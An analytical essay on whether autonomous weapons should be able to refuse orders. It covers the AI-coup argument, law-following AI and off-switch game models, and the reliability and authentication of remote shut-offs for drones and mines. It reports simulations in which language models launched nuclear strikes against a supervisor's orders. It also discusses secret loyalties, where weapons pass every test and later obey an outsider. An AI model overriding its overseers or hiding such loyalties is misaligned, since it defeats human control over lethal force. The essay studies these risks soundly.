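Countries differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. Grimal and Pollard compare American and German rules in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. An American soldier may disobey only if the act ordered is clearly unlawful, whereas a German soldier may also disobey an order that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. The American test is narrow because an army could hardly fight if every private reviewed every command. Refusing a lawful order is also an offence, so a soldier in doubt has good reason to obey.

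In March 1968 American troops killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had them flown to safety. But enough others obeyed that the killing went on for hours. Refusal had more effect in Moscow in August 1991, when the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament. The attempt to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards.

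Human refusal sometimes works, but no one should count on it as a safeguard. *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the common argument that machines are unacceptable because they lack human understanding and compassion. Many of the soldiers at My Lai also lacked compassion. A weapon able to refuse orders could be an improvement on the average soldier without matching Hugh Thompson.

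### What Petrov refused to do

The best-known example in this debate is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, although he never refused an order to fire. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer in a bunker that received alerts from Oko, the Soviet early warning system, when it reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Petrov broke protocol by declining to report the alert as a confirmed strike, according to Arab News. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alert.

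Petrov refused to vouch for a machine's report. He had no missiles to launch, and nobody had told him to launch any. Arab News credits him with preventing a retaliatory strike, but that is less certain because his superiors would still have had to decide on one, though he later said that none of them would have contradicted his report.

Petrov's story is therefore better evidence for keeping a person who can question a machine's output than for building weapons that can refuse orders. Software that followed his protocol would have passed on the alert. Petrov could check it because he knew roughly what a real attack should look like. In *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, Walker-Munro (2023) argues that military personnel need to be able to check an autonomous system's output before anyone gives an order.

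A programmer could add Petrov's reasoning to the software as a rule that treats a warning of only five missiles as a false alarm. But someone would have to think of the rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could attack with five missiles.

"They were lucky it was me on shift that night," Petrov told the BBC 30 years later. Another officer might have confirmed the strike. A large army will probably contain a few people like Thompson. But copies of a program behave in much the same way, so if every weapon in the army runs the same model, either all of them will refuse a particular criminal order or none will.

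### The coup argument

Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, points out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse to take part. If machines that obey one leader replace these people, the leader no longer has to persuade anyone. The machines need not replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

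In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders from the head of state, even if nobody planned for this when the army bought them.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government should refuse to act illegally, even when the people they work for order it. American law already obliges human agents to obey only lawful instructions. Officials also have reason to fear prosecution, whereas an AI agent has nothing of its own to lose. An AI agent that only tries to serve its boss, which the paper calls an "AI henchman", will break the law whenever the boss is likely to get away with it.

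In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose barring AI agents from certain government roles unless someone can show that the agents reliably obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They stress that the government should verify this before it gives the agents any power. Much is still unsettled. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to record a consensus.

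O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the law allows many immoral acts and sometimes requires them. A government that had already rewritten the law could use law-following weapons to enforce it. Such weapons would be more useful against a leader who has to break the law to take power.

An order's illegality may not be obvious when it is given. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency and lets the Assembly lift it. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, which gave legislators time to get into the building and vote. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later. A machine judging the order to enter the building would have had access to a presidential decree but no court ruling. Most of the soldiers carried out the order half-heartedly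 rather than refusing it, and that behavior would be harder to specify for a machine than refusal.

The coup argument is still the best reason to want weapons that can refuse orders, because soldiers' ability to refuse is a check that could disappear altogether. But the argument is about armies that do not exist yet. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, whereas most armed drones today still have crews who can refuse. Refusal would also do nothing about what Forethought calls secret loyalties, where a developer might train weapons to pass every test and later obey someone outside the chain of command. The Pentagon has a similar worry about hidden limits in its suppliers' models. A secret loyalty would also be harder to notice in a weapon whose owners already expect it to refuse some orders.

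### Judging an order with limited facts

Some orders are unlawful as worded, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Others are unlawful only because of facts the order does not state, such as what a truck beside a clinic is carrying. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can already read and reason about statutes without anyone translating them into code. This ability would help a weapon recognize that the order to shoot prisoners is unlawful, but the weapon could not find out what the truck is carrying by reasoning about the law.

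It is even harder for a weapon to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The commander may know that the shells in a truck are meant for a gun that is firing on a town, while the munition has only a camera image and coordinates. In a headquarters that uses an AI model, an officer who is about to break the law by mistake will probably mention a clinic near the target, but one who is breaking it deliberately can leave the clinic out. Forethought adds that a leader might use AI to write legal justifications good enough for the military's AI systems to accept.

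A weapon that had to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders would have an easier task, because clear cases can usually be identified from fewer facts. It would still carry out many unlawful strikes, but so do soldiers who follow the American rule.

Grimal and Pollard want much more than this. They describe a future AI whose separate components each make one determination about an order. It would keep verifying the target and reassessing whether the harm to civilians was proportionate. It would also look for signs that the order came from a human failing such as revenge or self-preservation. If it found human error, it would reject the order even if the order complied with the law of war. They think commanders may one day have a legal duty to use such systems and would have to respect their refusals.

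Grimal and Pollard compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake. They mention in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 Max. Acting on false readings from a single sensor, that system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down against the pilots' efforts, in two crashes that killed 346 people. The comparison shows how much an overriding system depends on its data. Checking an order for a revenge motive seems especially doubtful, because an angry officer can give a lawful order.

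### Two models of obedience

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have used simple mathematical models to work out when a machine should defer to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is unsure how much the human values a given action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow or stop it.

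Suppose, for example, that striking the truck beside the clinic scores 10 points if the truck carries ammunition and minus 20 if it carries medicine. Not striking scores zero. The drone's software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the truck carries ammunition. The officer can find out what is in the truck but sometimes makes the wrong choice.

| | Score if ammunition | Score if medicine | Expected score |
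|---|---|---|---|
| Strike without asking | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an officer who is always right | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Ask an officer who is wrong 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 6.8 |
| Ask an officer who is wrong 40% of the time | 6 | −8 | 3.2 |

Asking an officer who never errs doubles the expected score, because the officer stops every harmful strike and no others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision, and it does better if its estimates leave open whether the action is good or bad.

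The advantage shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. With these numbers, it disappears once the officer is wrong more than a third of the time. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding in it.

Overconfidence, like a poor officer, can lead the robot to strike without asking. If the software put the chance of ammunition at 98 per cent, striking without asking would have an expected score of 9.4. Asking an officer who is right nine times in ten would score only about 8.8, so the robot would not ask. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is too unsure is of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

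In this model, refusing is the best choice only in a narrow set of cases. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the target holds ammunition, striking without asking has an expected score of −5, and switching off scores 0. Asking an officer who errs 10 per cent of the time scores 3.5, but asking one who errs 40 per cent of the time scores −1, which is worse than switching off. The weapon should therefore refuse when a strike looks harmful and it either can ask only someone with poor judgement or can't reach anyone, which is common under jamming.

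In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot that learns what a human wants from a series of orders. They show that unless the human is perfectly rational, a robot with an accurate model of the human's aims does better by sometimes disobeying, because a robot that always obeys repeats all of the human's mistakes.

Suppose an officer gives 100 orders, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Carrying out a right order scores 1, carrying out a wrong one loses 5, and refusing either scores 0. A weapon that always obeys scores 90 − 50 = 40. A weapon with a good model might refuse eight of the wrong orders and five of the right ones, and would score 85 − 10 = 75. A weapon that lacks an important fact, such as which vehicles the enemy has captured, might refuse 50 right orders and only one wrong one, and would score 40 − 45 = −5.

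In the Berkeley simulations, too, missing information was the most damaging flaw. Robots that left out some of what the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered everything the human cared about, plus some irrelevant factors, still did better than robots that always obeyed. This is a reason to doubt that a small munition should be able to refuse orders, since it has far less information than the headquarters that launched it.

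Milli and colleagues also tested a precaution. The robot obeys its first ten orders while its software records how often it would have done something else. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. An army could similarly run refusal software during exercises, without letting it block orders, and count the lawful ones it would have blocked. Milli and colleagues advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

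These models deal with mistakes. Both assume that the human and the robot have the same goal, so they barely apply to an officer who wants to commit a crime. A robot that learns what a coup leader wants and serves it well would be more useful for the coup. The case for refusing criminal orders therefore has to rest on the law.

In the model of Milli and colleagues, a disobedient robot can not only refuse an order but also take a different action. A weapon should not be able to do that. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite simulations from 2025 in which language models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The models were older and the war was imaginary, but the results are a good reason to limit any disobedience to refusing orders to fire. A weapon should never be able to refuse an order to stop.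 Forethought similarly wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off switch that people control and that does not depend on the trained model.

### Whose rule is it?

A weapon that refuses an officer's order may be doing what its developer intended. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that this is still disobedience, because disobedience concerns the machine's dealings with its user. Some of the officer's authority has passed to whoever wrote the rule that led the weapon to refuse.

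If the manufacturer writes the rules for refusal, an unelected company limits what an elected government's forces can do, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. The manufacturer knows best how its product fails, but it has no special authority on the law of war. An exported weapon that applied the German standard would refuse some orders that an American soldier has to obey. A supplier's government could also build its foreign policy into the rules and present them as a legal safeguard.

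If the buyer's armed forces write the rule for when a weapon refuses an order, they keep command of the weapon. The rule could still stop a captain's mistaken order. It would protect much less against a coup, because the general leading it may be able to have the rule changed.

A rule in a public statute seems the best of these options. Elected legislators would have approved it and could amend it, and officers would know about it before they went into battle. The White House wants to prevent suppliers from blocking military AI, but a refusal that Congress required would not be the supplier's decision. Such a rule works less well in countries where parliament does what the ruler wants.

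Somebody would still have to interpret the statute when its meaning was unclear. Forethought discusses three ways to do this and finds dangers in all of them. If the weapon follows what the statute's drafters meant, they gain power through intentions nobody else can see in the text. If it defers to a committee or court, the members of that body could stage a coup themselves. If it relies on its own reading, someone may find a loophole. Forethought advises testing both the rules and the weapons on as many strange cases as possible before anyone uses them.

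### When refusing costs lives

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The ship's defensive weapons did not fire, and 37 sailors died. The following year the crew of another American warship, the *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A weapon that correctly refused the order to fire would have saved the airliner, but if the *Stark*'s weapons had refused such an order, the result would have been as deadly as their failure to fire was.

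An army that wants its weapons to be able to refuse some orders might limit refusal to attacks on ground targets and exempt defence against incoming missiles. An attack on a truck can often wait ten minutes, but a missile would have hit by then. Some ground attacks are urgent too, such as one on a gun that is shelling friendly troops. An enemy who learned the rules for refusal could exploit them, for instance by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. Soldiers can learn to recognise this trick within days, whereas a weapon might need new software.

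Holland Michel's more philosophical objection is that an officer whom a machine stops from breaking the law has not chosen to obey it. He argues that the officer's behaviour then counts neither as compliance nor as a breach, and that this undermines the human agency on which lawful use depends. The patients in the clinic would survive however the officer's behaviour is classified, so the practical version of the worry seems more important. An officer who expects the weapon to catch unlawful orders may check orders less carefully. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI can make people feel less responsible for mistakes and more willing to use force. If refusal software caught half of all unlawful orders but officers gave twice as many, the same number would be carried out as before.

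### Between obedience and refusal

The mildest compromise is for the weapon to warn the officer, record the order and then carry it out. Claude Gov's risk scores did part of this for the Pentagon. Johns and colleagues propose a slightly stronger measure, a checker that would send doubtful answers to a human. In addition to refusal, Forethought wants logs, and automatic alerts to independent people if anyone asks an AI system for help with a coup.

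A warning takes a few seconds and could prevent honest mistakes, such as forgetting the clinic. A record could deter an officer who expects an investigation. Neither would deter people who expect to control the investigators by the next morning.

A stronger option is for the weapon to refuse unless a second person agrees to override it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan designed their override this way. Forethought would require several people to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes of strategy, and might let a court veto unlawful orders. It also suggests splitting the weapons among many lower-ranking officers, so that a general could command a large force only through them.

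Letting two officers jointly override a weapon's refusal restores some of the old protection against coups, because a coup leader would again have to persuade people. It also suits cases where the officers have facts the software lacks. But both officers may want revenge, so the override would have been a weak protection at My Lai. It would also be too slow for missile defence.

The last compromise is for a weapon to refuse only the orders on a short public list. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. The ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature is also a short list, though it is meant to bind the people who use the weapons. O'Keefe and colleagues want refusal to cover a much broader set of laws, and Grimal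 and Pollard would even let weapons refuse some lawful orders.

A weapon needs few facts to follow a rule against firing in its home country, so the rule suits a munition better than a general duty to obey the law. In a cautious version, the weapon could check its location and refuse to fire at people inside the border, but this would also keep it from fighting an invading army. Forethought would make an exception for foreign invaders, but the weapon would then have to tell invaders from citizens, which may be no easier than telling ammunition from medicine. The rule also would not protect anyone abroad or stop robots from helping a coup by surrounding a parliament without firing.

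For weapons that fly themselves to a target, a short list of refusals fixed by statute seems most workable. A headquarters usually has more time and information, so it makes sense to add warnings and a second officer's approval there. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many such safeguards. But removing a published rule from thousands of weapons would require engineers to change the software and testers to keep quiet about it, and any of them could refuse.

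## How reliable and how secure a shut-off can be

A rule against firing inside the home country, an operator's abort button and a supplier's lock-out each help only if they avoid two kinds of failure. A missed stop leaves a weapon running when it should have halted, and a false stop halts a weapon that should have kept working.

### When a shut-off is worth having

A simple test weighs these failures against each other. A shut-off is worth having if

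*p* × *d* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L* + *A*

On the left, *p* is the share of missions that someone ought to stop, *d* is the chance that the shut-off then works, and *M* is the harm it averts when it does. On the right, *f* is the share of legitimate missions that the shut-off halts by mistake, *L* is the loss from each mistaken halt, and *A* is the expected loss per mission from enemy misuse of the shut-off.

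Suppose an army flies 10,000 missions and ought to stop 0.1 per cent of them, which is 10. A shut-off that works 95 per cent of the time will halt about 9.5 of those. If it also halts 1 per cent of the other 9,990 by mistake, it will wrongly stop about 100. With no enemy misuse, *M* then has to be more than about 10.5 times *L*. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Right stops | Wrong stops | *M* must exceed |
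|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.5 | 100 | 10.5 × *L* |
| The stop always works | 10 | 100 | 10 × *L* |
| The stop works half the time | 5 | 100 | 20 × *L* |
| False stops fall to 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 1.05 × *L* |
| The enemy has a 1% chance of halting all 10,000 missions | 9.5 | 200 (expected) | 21 × *L* |

Making the stop perfectly dependable barely changes the result, because so few missions need stopping. Cutting false stops changes it about tenfold.

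*M* and *L* depend on the weapon. If a loitering munition wrongly aborts its dive at a parked truck, the army loses the munition and the truck gets away. *L* is far larger for a ship's missile defences, as the attack on the *Stark* showed. Armies also rarely know *p*. If they ought to stop 1 per cent of missions instead of 0.1 per cent, *M* has to be only slightly larger than *L*.

### Mines that disarm themselves

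Landmines are some of the best field evidence on automatic shut-offs, because armies have laid self-destructing mines in large numbers and others have had to clear what remained. Aircraft or artillery scatter the mines, and a timer blows up each one after a set period, which on most American types is four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery should eventually run down and leave the mine inoperable.

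*Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, requires scattered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to do so within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine. If a tenth fail to self-destruct, the back-up mechanism must therefore disarm 99 in every 100 of those. The treaty is much weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines, requiring such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and giving no figures.

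Every mine has to stop being dangerous eventually, so *p* is close to 100 per cent and even a mediocre shut-off mechanism passes the cost test. The dispute is over how many mines stay dangerous because the mechanism fails.

The Pentagon has claimed far better reliability than the treaty requires. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an audit of American mine use in the 1991 Gulf War, reports the Pentagon's figure as 99.99 per cent of mines self-destructing. That figure relied on proving-ground tests of nearly 67,000 mines, none of which remained live. At that rate, about 12 of the roughly 118,000 such mines American forces used in the war should have failed to self-destruct, but a contractor that cleared one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977.

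The contractor's count has problems. It includes 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines, although the Pentagon said it had fired only 432. The Pentagon complained that the audit rested on assertion and speculation, but it gave GAO no alternative figures. Even if the contractor had misidentified nine mines in ten, the rest would be about 16 times the number the Pentagon's rate predicts for the whole war. The Army's field manual says 2 to 5 per cent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct. At that rate, roughly 2,400 to 5,900 would have survived, so nearly 2,000 in one sector is quite believable.

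Many of these mines may have had flat batteries by the time the contractor reached them, in which case the back-up had worked. But former employees told GAO that mines they thought were Gators, an air-dropped type, had exploded for no apparent reason more than a year after the war.

The mines also produce some false stops, because about 0.5 per cent fail an electronic self-test when they arm and blow up at once. These harm the army very little compared with the missed stops. Some American commanders in the Gulf were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass, partly because they could not count on the mines being gone by then.

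The United States still relies on these mechanisms. Interim rules from the Department of War (2025) require all activated US mines to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up, and call for continued checks on the reliability of both. The Army is testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, a dispenser that lays up to 960 mines (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*). At the manual's failure rate, between 19 and 48 mines from a full load would remain after their timers ran out.

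A weapon that self-destructs can endanger anyone nearby. In March 2026 Iranian state media showed what weapons experts identified as American Gator mines. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch, speaking to CBS News, warned about the mines' self-destruct setting and said that vehicles other than tanks might set them off.

### Why cluster bomblets did worse in Lebanon

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets that should explode on impact. The Israeli-made M85 bomblet has a self-destruct mechanism in case it doesn't, and governments long regarded it as the most reliable bomblet available. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared its test results with what deminers found in southern Lebanon after Israel used it there in 2006.

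| Weapon | Failures in tests or by official claim | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| American scatterable mines | 0.01% | At least 1.7%, if the count in Kuwait is right |
| M85 bomblet | 1.11% of 9,408 in Norwegian tests | About 10% in Lebanon |
| American artillery bomblets sent to Ukraine | 2.35% | At least 20%, by deminers' estimate |

The Norwegian test range is sand and gravel. A bomblet that lands on hard ground usually explodes on impact, so its self-destruct mechanism is rarely needed. In Lebanon, many bomblets fell in olive trees. The propellant charge also affected the failure rate. In the tests, 0.92 per cent of bomblets failed with a moderate charge and 1.47 per cent with a stronger one, which made the shell spin faster. Israeli guns could use an even stronger charge.

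Damage before arming had disabled both the impact fuze and the self-destruct mechanism in many of the duds. If two independent mechanisms each fail 10 per cent of the time, both will fail only 1 per cent of the time. When they share parts, one fault can disable both, and multiplying the rates gives a combined failure rate that is far too low. A drone's off switch has the same weakness if it shares a battery, an antenna or a computer with the system it has to stop.

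The manufacturer's side sometimes quoted an even lower figure for the M85, 0.06 per cent, by counting only duds that had armed. The Norwegian researchers put 133 supposedly harmless, unarmed duds of two types into cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 32 exploded. A promise of reliability can also change how soldiers behave. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that British troops in Iraq took less care with the M85 because they expected few duds.

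The figures for Ukraine are less certain. The Pentagon gave a dud rate of 2.35 per cent when it sent the shells in 2023. The Atlas News' *Ukraine Receives Cluster Munitions from U.S* (2023) contrasted this with a Congressional Research Service report that put real-world rates at around 10 to 30 per cent. *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* gives an estimate of at least 20 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid campaigns against cluster munitions, but its estimate draws on its experience of clearing the same bomblets elsewhere.

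Tests can occasionally be too harsh. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports a 23 per cent dud rate for rockets that testers had first cooled to −25°F (about −32°C). The Army had not retested them at Gulf temperatures. None of these rates applies directly to a drone, which does not spin out of an artillery shell, but they give good reason to distrust a failure rate measured only on a test range.

### A command meant for another aircraft

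On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, rolled onto its back during a test flight and crashed in the California desert. The aircraft had no fault, but it carried a flight termination system, which lets a safety officer destroy a test aircraft or rocket by radio before it can reach a populated area. The programme's manager told Norris that a team more than 250 kilometres away was testing its own termination signal, and that the Global Hawk was flying high enough to receive it.

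According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, the drone responded to the command by shutting down its engine, erasing its classified data and setting its flaps for a spiral dive. The $45 million mistake began with a stray signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. FlightGlobal reported that Nellis and the drone's own range at Edwards belonged to separate areas, so nobody had to coordinate their frequencies.

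Flight termination systems of the time commonly used a simple sequence of three audio tones that did not identify the sender or the intended aircraft. In November 2001 a similar accident destroyed a Strategic Target System, a target rocket for missile defence tests. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) lists both accidents among the reasons the Air Force and NASA developed an encrypted replacement.

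### Proving that a command is genuine

In the replacement, each message identifies the range, the transmitter and the aircraft. A receiver ignores messages addressed to a different aircraft, which alone should have saved the Global Hawk. Each message is also encoded using a secret key, a long number that the transmitter and receiver share. Someone without the key can imitate the radio signal but can't produce a command that the receiver will accept.

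An enemy might still record a genuine stop command and broadcast it again later. To prevent this, each message contains a number that goes up with every command and that the enemy cannot change without the key. If the receiver has already accepted number 57, it rejects 57 and everything below it.

These checks can also block a genuine stop command. The receiver will reject the command if a technician loads the wrong key or a replacement transmitter starts counting again from one. The American system therefore includes an instruction to reset the counter, which must also be protected. Tow and Arce say the equipment also requires locked cabinets or controlled rooms, and special training. A test range with a handful of aircraft can manage this, but it would be much harder for an army that issues thousands of cheap drones a week to crews in trenches.

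Ciphers also become outdated faster than weapons. The designers chose one called Triple DES around 2002, and the American standards agency stopped approving it for encrypting new data after 2023. A missile may stay in storage longer than those two decades, so there must be a secure way to update its receiver.

### Jamming, capture and insiders

Authentication doesn't help if the command doesn't arrive. Jamming reduces *d*, and an enemy can jam the signal without understanding the code. Friendly equipment can have the same effect. Powerful radars near one American launch range have temporarily prevented safety officers from sending termination commands.

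Captured equipment is a more lasting problem. Ukraine and Russia regularly recover each other's drones, and a laboratory with enough time may be able to extract a key from a receiver. If the whole fleet shares one key, one recovered drone could let the enemy stop them all. Giving each drone its own key limits the loss to the captured drone, but the army then has to keep track of thousands of keys and give each crew the right ones.

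Digital signatures are a better method. Headquarters signs commands with a private key that never leaves it, and each weapon carries only a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Taking apart a captured drone would not let the enemy forge commands for the others. It might still help them remove the shut-off from that drone, or find a flaw in the receiver's software that every other drone shares.

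Cryptography also cannot protect against someone who has permission to use the key. The receiver accepts a command from a bribed technician just as it accepts one from the chief of staff. When Elon Musk reportedly ordered the Starlink outage near Kherson, nobody had to break into SpaceX's network. An army can require two people to approve each stop, or limit how many weapons a single command can halt. Both measures slow a legitimate order to stop the whole fleet, for example after someone finds a dangerous fault.

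A shared secret also makes the formula misleading, because an enemy who has learned it will probably wait to use it until the worst possible moment for the defender. A hundred false stops spread over a year of war are a nuisance, but if a hundred air-defence missiles fail during one raid, the army may lose the power station they were guarding. The average can be the same in both cases, so an estimate of *A* should account for what the enemy could do at that worst moment.

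### A signal to stop or a signal to go on

Jamming prevents a shut-off when the weapon needs a signal to stop, and causes an unintended one when the weapon needs a signal to operate, as a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link does.

Suppose the enemy jams the link on 30 per cent of the army's 10,000 missions. If the drones need a signal to stop, the army will halt about 6.7 of the 10 missions it should halt, down from 9.5, and will still lose 100 good ones. *M* has to be about 15 times *L*. If the drones need a continuous signal to keep going, every jammed mission ends early. The army will halt 9.7 of the 10 bad missions but lose nearly 3,100 good ones, so *M* has to be more than 300 times *L*.

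Few conventional weapons could justify that, but a multiple of 300 is easy to accept for nuclear warheads because an unauthorised explosion could be so much worse than the failure of one warhead. The comparison also changes if each permission lasts longer, as with the renewal signal Zittrain proposed for tanks. A drone with a daily code would keep working through most jamming, but an army could not use the code to call off an attack already under way. Since theft and mistaken attacks need different remedies, an army could use both a daily code for drones in storage and a stop command for drones in flight.

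*Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) describes a flight termination system on the American test ranges. A circuit on the aircraft monitors its power and the incoming signal, and can end the flight by itself if both fail. Operators can turn this function on or off by radio.

A third option is a shut-off that needs no signal. A safety officer watching a rocket may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide whether to destroy it, and may destroy one that was not in danger of going astray, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. NASA developed a unit that makes the decision on board, and launches from federal ranges were due to need one from 2025. An enemy cannot forge or jam the command because none is sent, but the unit depends on its own sensors and on rules written before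 the launch. This works well for rockets because the main question is whether the rocket is off course, which is much easier to answer than whether a truck is carrying medicine.

### Testing for rare events

Proving that a mechanism rarely fails takes many trials. If each trial has a chance *q* of failure, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some limit, testers need enough trials without a failure that a mechanism failing at exactly that limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The number needed is roughly 3 divided by the limit. King and colleagues give the exact numbers as 299 trials for a limit of 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. If one trial fails, the second number rises to 4,742.

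American launch rules, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, require the equipment that sends a destruct command to have a predicted reliability of 99.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Because the figure is a prediction, engineers can calculate it without running the whole system 3,000 times. The rules also require that no single fault can block a stop command or send an unwanted one. By March 2011 the new encrypted system had supported about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure, but at 95 per cent confidence that record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent.

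Combat will supply the missing evidence only slowly. Every legitimate mission gives the army some information about false stops, but in the example above only 10 missions in 10,000 show whether the stop works when someone needs it. If all 10 stops worked, the true success rate could still be as low as 74 per cent. Exercises can provide more trials, provided the testers jam the link, drain the batteries and use equipment that has spent a winter in a depot.

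A large sample is not enough either. With 67,000 mines tested and none left live, the Pentagon had more than twice as many trials as it needed to support its claim of one failure in 10,000. But that calculation assumes that the mines will face the same conditions in war as on the proving ground.

This assumption is even harder to satisfy for a trained model that has to refuse certain targets. Testers can take 3,000 fuzes from a production line, and each may have its own defect. If they show the same picture of an ambulance to 3,000 drones running the same model, they learn little more than from one drone. They need 3,000 different scenes that resemble what the drones will encounter, including ambulances that nobody has photographed yet and trucks that the enemy has disguised. Someone also has to decide which scenes call for a refusal, and lawyers may disagree about the difficult ones.

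A separate stop circuit is easier to check because it has only one function, and testers can try it under heat, cold, vibration and jamming without anticipating every street the drone might fly over. An army would learn much less about missed stops than about false ones from silent trials of a model's refusals during exercises, because exercises rarely include an officer who is seriously trying to commit a crime.

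Retraining a model to recognise a new enemy vehicle may also change how it responds to an ambulance. An army that updates its drones every month therefore has to repeat the tests every month or use drones whose refusals nobody has checked.

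## Who answers when a weapon refuses or is switched off

An army that skips those tests may not discover that a weapon wrongly refuses orders until someone dies. No treaty specifically settles who is responsible for that death, or for a death that follows a supplier's decision to switch a weapon off. Courts and governments would have to apply older rules about soldiers who commit crimes, states that help other states, and companies that sell faulty goods. Responsibility would depend largely on whether the dead are the buyer's own soldiers or another country's civilians.

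### A supplier disables a weapon and the buyer's soldiers die

Suppose the supplier's government orders the manufacturer to lock the buyer's air-defence battery to force the buyer to negotiate. An hour later, an enemy missile kills ten of the buyer's soldiers.

If a supplier remotely locks a buyer's air-defence battery and an enemy missile then hits the buyer, the supplier is not normally responsible for the strike, because the enemy fired the missile. States may stop supplying arms unless they have promised otherwise, but locking a battery that the buyer already owns might break the sale agreement or an alliance treaty. The buyer could also argue that the lock violated its sovereignty, but no court seems to have tested that argument.

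The buyer may have signed away most of its other claims. DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024), a textbook chapter for American officials, explains that the same terms apply to every government-to-government sale. Under those terms, the buyer covers the United States against liability for the deaths of the buyer's own personnel, and the two governments settle disputes by consultation. According to the DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs such sales, the Defense Department generally buys the weapon under the same contract clauses it uses for its own purchases. The manufacturer's contract is therefore with Washington, and a buyer with a warranty claim would have to ask Washington to pursue it, even if Washington had ordered the lock.

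The battery's commander has not committed a war crime by losing the use of a weapon. The soldiers' families might sue their own government for relying on equipment that a foreigner could turn off. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), Britain's Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims over inadequate equipment. American law generally bars soldiers from suing their government for injuries they suffer in service.

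The families could also sue the company, and a recent American case bears on their chances. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had supervised him poorly. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a wounded soldier's suit to go ahead, by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* concludes that people suing a contractor can now get further by showing that the company's actions differed from what the government wanted.

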